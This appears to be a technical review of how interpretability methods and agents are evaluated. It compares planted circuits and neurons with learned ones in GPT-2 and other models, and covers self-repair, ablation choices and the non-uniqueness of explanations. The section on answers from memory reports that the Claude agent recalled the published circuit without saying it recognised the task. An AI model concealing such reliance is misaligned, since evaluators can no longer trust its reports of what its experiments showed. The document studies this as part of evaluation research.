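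Having workers label all 50,000 available images would have cost about $600 per description, so the researchers used 180 images for each. They chose these with the help of SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, favouring images likely to affect the correlation most. They then reweighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Three workers rated each image, and the whole study cost $2,160.

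Workers made errors about 23% of the time, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. If 5% of images contain a concept, an image with three yes votes out of three has only a 66% chance of containing it, and an image with two out of three has a 15% chance. The researchers calculated such probabilities instead of relying only on majority votes. In one version, they replaced the fixed 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each image.

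The team ran MAIA on GPT-4o, which was newer and cheaper than GPT-4V. Describing 100 neurons cost about $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for the transformer. About 10 of the ResNet-50 runs and 20 of the transformer runs returned no description at first, so the team repeated them. The costs include those repeats, but the quality scores exclude the failed attempts.

| Method | ResNet-50, majority vote | ResNet-50, votes and SigLIP | Transformer, majority vote | Transformer, votes and SigLIP |
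|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.122 | 0.180 | 0.121 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.104 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.118 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.083 | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.126 |

MAIA came last in three of the four columns and third in the other. Its average over both networks ranked fourth of five with SigLIP and last with majority votes. INVERT, which beat it on both averages, simply picks the class label that best separates a neuron's high activations from its low ones. The lower rankings are not settled, though. An earlier version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which used half as many images and two raters per image, ranked MAIA third on average.

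Linear Explanations beats MAIA by a statistically significant margin on both networks. It had the advantages of fitting concepts to the whole range of a neuron's activations, which is what the test measures, and of learning those concepts from SigLIP. But it also leads when the ratings are combined by majority vote, which does not use SigLIP. Even its best score, 0.245, corresponds to only about 6% of the variation in activations, although noisy ratings probably lower every score.

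Oikarinen and colleagues attribute MAIA's low rank to its descriptions, which vary in quality and cover only strong activations. MAIA's description of one ResNet-50 neuron, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", was the best of the five, but for other neurons it answered "Undetermined Selectivity", which no worker could look for in a picture. The focus on strong activations comes partly from the prompt's instruction to describe the concepts that "maximally activate" a neuron, although the test also covers concepts that activate it less.

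### The one ranking that can be compared

MAIA and MILAN are the only automated methods with published results on both the planted neurons and trained ones. MAIA beat MILAN on the synthetic neurons and, in the generated-image check, on all three trained networks. *Beyond Top Activations* also compared them in a preliminary round that used SigLIP in place of crowd workers, then left MILAN out of the crowd study. In that round, MAIA scored 0.140 to MILAN's 0.092 on ResNet-50 and 0.150 to 0.019 on the transformer. The method that did better on the planted test therefore also did better on trained neurons, even when the networks, scoring method and underlying model changed.

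This is weak evidence that rankings transfer. With only two methods, the planted and real rankings would agree half the time by chance. MILAN was also the weakest of the eight methods in the preliminary round on both networks, and on the transformer it had to work with a kind of activation it was not designed for. MAIA's win over MILAN is therefore little evidence of how it would do against stronger methods.

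Nobody appears to have published scores for CLIP-Dissect, INVERT or Linear Explanations on the 85 synthetic neurons. These methods might have beaten MAIA there too, in which case the planted test would have ranked them correctly, or they might have lost. MAIA's poor results in the crowd study are compatible with either outcome, so they don't show that the planted test failed.

Even if those scores existed, differences in the underlying model (GPT-4V versus GPT-4o), the neurons and the metrics would complicate the comparison. The metric may matter most. CLIP-Dissect and MAIA scored about the same on ResNet-152 when Rott Shaham and colleagues used generated images, but CLIP-Dissect scored clearly higher on ResNet-50 by SigLIP-assisted correlation. MAIA's published scores also may not apply to later versions that use other models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective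 Agent* (2025) adapted MAIA's tools for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version of MAIA with small vision models that run locally.

A better-controlled test would run every method on both sets of neurons, keep the same model inside MAIA, and score all the descriptions by correlation. The synthetic neurons return an activation for any image, so the researchers' sampling and rating procedure would work on them unchanged. At the crowd study's price of $2.16 per description, rating five methods on all 85 synthetic neurons would cost about $920.

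## Circuits built into a network compared with circuits it learned

The synthetic neurons above each work alone, but most of what a trained network does depends on components working together. To test methods for finding circuits, researchers therefore plant a whole circuit, either by compiling a program into a network or by constraining how a network trains. The tests below evaluate search algorithms rather than agents, but an agent that removes a component and watches the output relies on the same experiment, so it has the same weaknesses.

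### A program compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. The compiler implements operations that change the value at each position separately as layers of neurons, and operations that move information between positions as attention heads.

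One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input x a c x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler lists the program's variables and the values they can take, translates each operation into neurons or an attention head, and arranges the pieces in layers in a workable order. In the finished network, a layer of neurons writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages these numbers over all positions so far. The network carries 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one marks whether the token is an "x", and one holds the fraction.

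A Tracr network has the standard transformer design, apart from a missing rescaling step, and training could in principle produce the same weights but in practice wouldn't. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of a Tracr network's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. Each variable has its own dimensions, so an experimenter can follow the computation just by reading the activations. Many circuits in language models merely make some words more likely than others, and Tracr's programs cannot express circuits of this kind.

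Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the numbers at each position into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. For the "x" program, 6 dimensions worked as well as 14. A compressed sorting program also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. The original marked each token's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed version seems to use the size of a single number. Training that one matrix therefore made the original program a partly wrong description of how the network works.

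Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a "minimum bar". They add that a method could fail such a test and still work on a real model if it relies on properties that only trained networks have.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

InterpBench starts from the other end, with networks that learn by ordinary gradient descent. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. During training, Gupta and colleagues penalise each network for three things:

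- **Wrong answers** on the task.
- **Assigned components that don't play their role.** The researchers run the program on one input but take one variable's value from a second input. They make the same swap in the network, at the component assigned to that variable, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
- **Unassigned components that affect the result.** The researchers swap the activations of a component with no role and penalise any departure from the correct output.

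Without the last penalty, a network can pass the other two checks while unassigned components do part of the computation. The 16 main networks were trained until they passed both swap tests on every validation example.

InterpBench's weights look much more natural than Tracr's. For the "x" program, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one layer with that of an ordinarily trained network, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 6.87 for Tracr and 0.16 for InterpBench.

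They also compared how the networks respond to ACDC, a search algorithm that ablates connections one at a time, replacing their activations so that they no longer pass on their usual information, and discards those that matter little. The researchers ran ACDC at different levels of strictness, ablated everything it had rejected, and recorded the accuracy that remained. Over five tasks, these accuracies correlated at 0.80 with those of ordinarily trained networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr. So the weights are similar in size to those of ordinarily trained networks, and ACDC behaves fairly similarly on both. Neither measurement shows that ordinary training would have divided up the computation as the planted circuit does.

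The networks are also tiny, perform one task each and have too few features to show superposition. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless argue that a method that fails on InterpBench will not give faithful results on large language models. One of their own findings gives reason to doubt this. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, were very small in these networks, possibly because training had continued until the swap tests were perfect. Two search methods that rely on gradients did worse than ACDC, and the researchers suggest that the small gradients could be the reason. If so, a side effect of planting the circuits lowered those methods' scores on InterpBench.

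For 69 of the 86 networks, Gupta and colleagues made the penalty on unassigned components stricter by swapping about half of those components at once. They did this to discourage backup behaviour, in which some unassigned components become active when others are disturbed. Backups would make the answer key wrong, so anyone building a planted circuit has good reason to train them away, but networks that nobody designed often have backups.

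### A circuit that GPT-2 learned

The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues texts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the indirect object, Mary. On average, the correct name's logit is 3.56 higher than the other name's, a difference that makes the correct name about 35 times as likely.

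Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that John has appeared twice. Four "S-inhibition" heads carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it shifts the attention of three "name mover" heads away from John. The name movers attend to Mary instead and copy her name to the output. The circuit is so well known that GPT-5 could describe its main groups of heads in an answer reprinted in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026).

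A programmer would probably use one component for each step, as Gupta and colleagues did in the simplified version they planted for InterpBench. GPT-2 uses several heads for most steps. Two other heads work against the name movers by lowering the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

Some heads also have more than one function. The circuit includes induction heads, which researchers named for their ability to continue a repeated sequence, such as following A B C A B with C. Here, they instead help to signal where the first "John" is.

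When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the name. The researchers called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. Four of the eight had closely resembled name movers before the ablation, while one normally attends to John and copies that name. "Backup" describes only their role in this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that some of them also move names in ordinary text when nothing has been ablated.

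Gupta and colleagues measured how often the output changed when they swapped one component's activations for those from another input. In the planted indirect-object circuit, the median was 99% for components with a role, and no other component exceeded 0.1%. In GPT-2, the average was 2.8% for components inside the published circuit and 0.9% for those outside it. Part of this difference arises because each role in the planted circuit occupies a whole layer of four heads, so each swap there replaced more of the network at once.

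### How much of the damage later components repair

Researchers call it self-repair when later components make up for an ablated one. Rushing and Nanda measure it as an attention head's direct effect minus the drop in the correct word's logit when they ablate the head. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to that logit without passing through later components. If a head adds 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

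Self-repair also occurs in models other than GPT-2. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. Self-repair was strongest for middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, which rules it out as a general explanation.

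Rushing and Nanda found self-repair of single heads in several families of models on ordinary text, mostly in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. It could be almost absent on one token and larger than the head's whole contribution on another, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction.

Backup heads explain only part of this, and components that normally oppose the ablated one explain another part. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task to two such opposing heads.

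Some self-repair is a side effect of how a language model rescales its activations. Before producing its logits, the model divides its activations by a measure of their overall size. Ablating a head often reduces that size, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. It cannot happen in a Tracr network, because Tracr leaves out this rescaling step.

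### What the experimenter sees

An invented example shows how self-repair can mislead an agent. The agent ablates one head at a time and keeps those whose removal reduces Mary's lead over John by at least 20%. The table gives each part's contribution to that lead before and after the agent ablates name mover A.

| Part | Planted, before | Planted, after | Learned, before | Learned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
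| Name mover A | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Name movers B and C | none | none | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Backup heads | none | none | 0 | 1.0 |
| Opposing heads | none | none | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| Mary's lead | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

In the planted network, removing the head eliminates the lead, so the agent correctly keeps the head. In the learned network, head A contributes 2.0 of a final lead of 4.0, but removing it reduces the lead by only 10%, so the agent discards it. If B and C behave like A, the agent discards them too and reports that none of the three heads matters.

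A lower cut-off would fix this example, but the agent couldn't learn that from a planted test. In InterpBench's indirect-object network, every component with a role changed at least 48% of outputs, so any cut-off between 0.1% and 48% gives a perfect score. No cut-off gives a perfect score for GPT-2, because some components outside the published circuit have larger effects than some inside it. Errors in the published circuit may account for some of that overlap, since nobody knows the true circuit.

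Ablating heads in groups takes a lot of computation, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 487,344 groups of three. Even ablating the right group reduced the lead by only 5%. Measuring direct effects is a better way to find name movers, and Wang and colleagues found them this way. But it misses heads that act through other heads, so they had to work backwards through the network, checking at each stage what influenced the heads they had already found.

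Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about circuit searches despite self-repair. A search only has to decide whether a component is in or out of the circuit, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. On this view, a search will mostly make mistakes about borderline components. The name movers are an exception, since they are central to the task and GPT-2 still made up for nearly all of their loss.

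Backups also weaken the usual check on a finished circuit, which is to measure its faithfulness, the share of performance that remains when researchers ablate everything outside it. Wang and colleagues imagine a network with two identical circuits that can each do the task alone. An explanation that includes only one of them would score 100% but omit half the mechanism. They therefore also removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full network to see whether the two still behaved alike. The two did when the heads were chosen at random or as whole groups, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

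### The boundary depends on the ablation

An ablation removes different information depending on whether the experimenter replaces a component's output with zeros, its average, or its activations from another input. If every sentence in a test calls for a name, replacing a name mover's output with its average over those sentences removes the information about which name comes next but keeps the information that a name comes next, while replacing it with zeros removes both.

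Wang and colleagues used averages as replacement values and found that their circuit retained 87% of the full network's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%. They varied the replacement values, ablated connections instead of whole heads, and ablated either every position in the sentence or only those that the circuit leaves out. The test closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which ablated connections at specific positions, gave a median score well over 100%, so the circuit alone favoured Mary more strongly than the full network did.

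Even in a compiled network, whether a connection counts as part of the circuit can depend on how its activations are replaced. In the Tracr network for counting "x", one connection gives the attention head only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Swapping in activations from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems to lie outside the circuit. Replacing them with zeros destroys the positions, so by that test the connection is essential. An earlier evaluation used the circuit defined by zeros to grade three search algorithms that work by swapping, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit defined by swapping, with two of the algorithms adapted to work on connections, all three were perfect.

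InterpBench's circuits are likewise clean only under some ablations. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, swapping the activations of unassigned components had essentially no effect. Setting the activations to zero instead changed the output at least 75% of the time for half of those components. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

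The natural ablation for a planted circuit is the one its makers used in training. For a learned circuit, the experimenter has to decide what counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating with zeros if the experimenter wants the GPT-2 circuit to include whatever decides that a name comes next, and with averages if the experimenter takes that as given. Two agents could therefore draw different boundaries around the same circuit and both be right.

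### More realistic tests since 2025

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, remove some of this freedom by fixing the ablation in advance. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers four tasks, from indirect objects to school science questions, and four pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each test input comes with fixed altered versions that supply the replacement activations. The benchmark scores a circuit's faithfulness as

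f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full network) − m(nothing)),

where m is the difference between the logits of two answers and "nothing" means that everything is ablated. If m is 4 for the full network, 0 with everything ablated and 3 for the circuit, then f is 0.75. To avoid depending on one cut-off, the benchmark combines f over circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the connections.

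None of the pretrained models has a known circuit, so Mueller and colleagues also trained an InterpBench-style network for the indirect-object task, where they can score how well a method ranks true connections above false ones. The benchmark therefore includes both planted and learned circuits, but it scores methods on a different scale for each. It can show whether the methods place in the same order on both, but not how much their performance drops on learned circuits.

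The best circuit-finding methods in MIB estimate each component's importance from gradients or related quantities, or learn which components they can switch off. On InterpBench, ACDC beat simple versions of both approaches, although a refined gradient method roughly matched it. This may mean that rankings on planted circuits don't transfer to learned ones, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, models and versions of the methods.

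*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition built on MIB improved their results by combining methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Such a filter might sometimes remove important heads, because self-repair can make their measured effects vary widely between inputs.

Gupta and colleagues suggest making planted networks more realistic by having each one implement many circuits. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead trains a model on natural language with a design that lets only a fixed number of neurons fire at a time. Researchers can see exactly which neurons are active and what each adds to the output, and can check whether a sparse autoencoder recovers them. Because training still determines what each neuron responds to, researchers can use this information to grade a list of active components, but they need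 more to grade an agent's description of what those components do.

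## Agents re-explaining circuits that researchers had already described

Researchers have published descriptions of every component in a handful of circuits in real language models. Evaluators can ask an agent to explain the same components and compare its answers with the published ones, which tests the agent on networks that nobody designed. Haklay and colleagues did this for six circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, and they spend much of the paper explaining why the comparison is less informative than it looks.

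### One agent, six circuits

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. For each component of a known circuit, it received 20 example prompts and the component's position, such as layer 9, head 9, and had to work out what the component does. It could use the logit lens, patch activations, see which tokens a head attends to and write new prompts. After the agent had explained every component, Claude grouped the components by function, using only the written explanations.

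| Task | What the model must do | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Name who receives the drink | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | End a war that began in 1732 in a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 neuron layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | Complete "CE" for Chief Executive Officer | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
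| Coloured objects | Give the colour of one of three objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Say which object is in Box F | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

GPT-5 judged each explanation by picking the closest of the published group descriptions for that circuit, and the agent scored a point if the component belonged to that group. The test is therefore multiple choice, with two to seven options per circuit, some of them correct much more often than others. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 heads belong to the same group, so an agent that gave every head that group's description would score 62.5%.

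Haklay and colleagues ran the agent three times on each task. It made 6,382 tool calls in all, about 14 for each component it analysed. They compared it with a baseline in which Claude received the results of a fixed set of experiments and wrote its explanation in a single pass. Both systems came fairly close to the human explanations without consistently matching them, and the agent did about as well as the baseline.

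The agent seems to have scored no higher when it chose its own experiments, but the score may be too coarse to detect an improvement. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small is one of the name movers, which copy the recipient's name. In one run, the agent wrote new prompts and reported that the head works for people's names but not for companies or celestial bodies. The judge only had to recognise a name mover, so this detail could not raise the score. The agent also said the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense". None of its experiments could have shown this, but the claim could not lower the score.

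### Published descriptions as an answer key

Some of the published descriptions are doubtful. An earlier study of Pythia-160M had labelled head 6 in layer 2 a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not show this consistently, so Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 ordinary texts. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label came from work on indirect-object sentences and might still be right for those.

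The large group in entity tracking has the same problem. Its 40 "value fetcher" heads are supposed to find the object in the queried box and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the examples, and one did so in just 2%. For five heads, the logit lens favoured a wrong object from the prompt more than half the time. If each head slightly favours the right object, the 40 could still retrieve it together, but the label would then describe the group better than it describes most of the heads. An agent could therefore lose a point for accurately describing one of them.

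### Answers from memory

The published circuits are also in the training data. Without running any experiments, Claude listed 16 of the 18 heads in the answer key for the indirect-object circuit under their correct roles, along with two wrong entries. In its reports, the agent never said that it recognised the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so the reports didn't reveal that it already knew the circuit. It also made mistakes on the circuit it could recite, so a mediocre score doesn't rule out recall.

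Claude said it did not know the entity-tracking circuit, but it guessed that early heads would tie each object to its box, and later heads would find the queried box and copy its object. This guess is close to the published account because there are few other plausible ways to solve the task. An agent can therefore do well without learning anything about the network.

To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results on the indirect-object task. They shuffled each result at random and returned a mixture to the agent:

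(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result.

The agent sees the true result when α is 0 and only the shuffled result when α is 1. For both the agent and the one-shot baseline, performance barely changed until α reached about 0.7, then fell sharply.

The fall is evidence against pure recall. The agent knew each head's layer and number, so a model that only recited the paper would not have needed any results. The flat stretch before the fall is harder to interpret, because Claude may have filled gaps from memory or recovered the pattern despite the noise.

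Recovery is plausible. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the recipient's name, and shuffling moves that weight to a different word in each prompt. At α = 0.7, the name gets at least 24% and the wrong word gets about 56%. A single prompt would be misleading, but over ten prompts the name is the only word that gets extra attention every time. At α = 0.9, the name is guaranteed only 8%, which is easy to miss.

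The test cannot measure how much memory helped when the results were genuine, because an agent that trusts convincing false results over its memory may still rely on memory when the two agree.

### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. One set of weights in a head determines which tokens it attends to (the KQ weights), and another determines what it copies from them (the OV weights). The researchers swapped each set separately for every pair of heads in a circuit, ran 40 examples and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. The distance between two heads is

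dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ.

The agent's groups then get a silhouette score. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which lies between −1 and 1. A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33, and one with a = 0.3 and b = 0.2 scores −0.33. The table gives the average score over all heads. Its last column gives Kendall's τ, the rank correlation between groupings' silhouette scores and their agreement with the experts' grouping.

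| Task | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
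| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

Expert groupings score higher than random ones on every task, so the measure captures something real. The agent's average score is also above random on every task, though usually well below the experts'. Because the agent's runs vary so much, researchers could use the measure to pick the most coherent grouping from several runs.

On Pythia-160M, the score was almost unrelated to the expert labels. Four of the seven published groups for this model contain a single head, and by the usual convention a head alone in its group scores 0 regardless of its behavior. One of these four heads is the disputed previous-token head. The mismatch could come from problems with the labels or with the measure, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

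The swap test measures only how well an agent groups the heads, so an agent that grouped them perfectly but described every group wrongly would still get a full score. Backup heads could also skew the results, since two very different heads will look interchangeable if the rest of the network compensates for the swap.

### Several explanations that fit one network

Grading against an answer key, even a carefully checked one, assumes that each circuit has one right explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one setting of its parameters. Similarly, an explanation would be identifiable if it were the only one that passed the field's usual tests.

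Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either case. The intermediate steps differ, so these are different explanations of how a network gets its answer.

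Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average, for a total of about 45,500. Next they worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's variables when the neurons' values were swapped between inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

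As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation.

An explanation of an XOR network has to fit only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which should rule out many explanations. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this, since networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations each, up to about four gates. But they also found more explanations in networks with more parts, and a language model has vastly more parts than these networks. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

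Another reply is that uniqueness may not matter. Someone who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour can use any explanation that lets them do so. Similarly, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This reply is reasonable for many uses, but it does not help a tester who marks one published answer as correct and all others as wrong.

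A third possibility is to use stricter criteria. In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes judging rivals by several "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why some restriction is necessary. Matching an algorithm to a network requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that any network can be matched to any algorithm if this map can be arbitrarily complicated. Most researchers allow only linear maps, so their results depend on the network storing information linearly.

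### The same question in pretrained models

Exhaustive searches of this kind are impossible in a language model, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran one on a small group of neurons. Three models answered questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("which country?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then favoured the intermediate answer (France in this example) over the final one (Paris). Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the switch. Two agents could therefore each correctly report a set of neurons that changes the answer, yet name entirely different neurons.

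Different circuits can reflect the same mechanism, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a token from earlier in the text. They extracted 75 circuits with the same method, using groups of tokens that ranged from rare to common. The circuits had different connections, but those extracted with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method had apparently selected different connections from the same underlying computation.

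Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method instead and got a much less reassuring result. Mahale searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and the circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Mahale converted each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Pairs of settings gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common attributed it mainly to late layers. Differences in circuit size caused part of this disagreement, but when Mahale held size fixed and left it out of the statement, the attribution still changed in 27% of pairs.

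The two results are compatible. Makou and colleagues tested the same question on different inputs, whereas Mahale's settings include different ablations and measures of success, which test different questions about the network.

Narrower claims may avoid much of the difficulty. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested claims such as "some set of at most two heads carries the answer", which are true whether one set qualifies or several. They derived how many interventions it takes to test such a claim at a chosen error rate, and certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models. But such a claim gives little information about how the heads work, which is what an agent is supposed to explain.

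Planting a circuit does not remove the problem, because the builder knows one correct description of the network but there may be others. An agent that reported another correct description would get no credit. The XOR networks were even simpler than most planted ones.

### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) avoid choosing among explanations by asking only whether two models share one. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

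To compare models A and B, they make a variant of A by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They then check whether A's activations are more similar to the variant's or to B's, measuring similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other. They repeat this with A and B swapped. If A and B work the same way, the variant should be the closer match about half the time, and if they work differently, nearly always. If the variant is the closer match s times in n rounds of two comparisons, the score is 1 − |s/n − 1|, which is 1 when the models are indistinguishable and 0 when the variant is always the closer match.

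Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on planted networks. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and used InterpBench's training method to make 100 networks for each. Four algorithms sort the list and two count duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network scored 0.01 on average.

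Sun and Toneva then applied the score to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits, each consistent across model sizes. The score averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A method that worked on planted networks therefore also gave the expected answer on learned ones. However, that answer came from published circuits, which Sun and Toneva had also used to decide which components they could safely alter.

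The score could be used to compare a planted network with a learned one that performs the same task. A low score would be a warning that an agent's success on the planted network may not carry over to the learned one. The score can't be used to grade an agent's explanation, because computing it doesn't produce another explanation to compare with the agent's.

### Agents on planted circuits and on one in Llama

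Recall is less of a problem if the circuits have never been published as findings. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) described all 163 components in 84 of InterpBench's 86 networks, using the programs that the networks implement. They left out the two indirect-object networks because agents might remember the answer.

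The agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the network, with up to three attempts. It then gives the component one of five role tags, such as "aggregator", describes what the component does, and infers the task of the whole circuit. Two language models graded the descriptions as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower grade counted.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a learned circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They worked out the components' reference roles themselves, and three people graded the agent's descriptions. The last column of the table shows those grades converted to the scale of the planted description score, where 1 means every description was right.

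| Model inside HyVE | Planted, role tag | Planted, task | Code that ran | Planted, description | Llama-3-8B, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.25 | not run |

Gemini narrowly had the best description score on the planted circuits but by far the worst on the learned circuit in Llama, where it got seven of the ten components wrong. A pass mark of 0.5 on the planted test would have accepted Gemini and rejected GPT-5.4, which did well on Llama. On these figures, the planted scores did not predict the agents' scores on the learned circuit, their ranking or which of them would pass.

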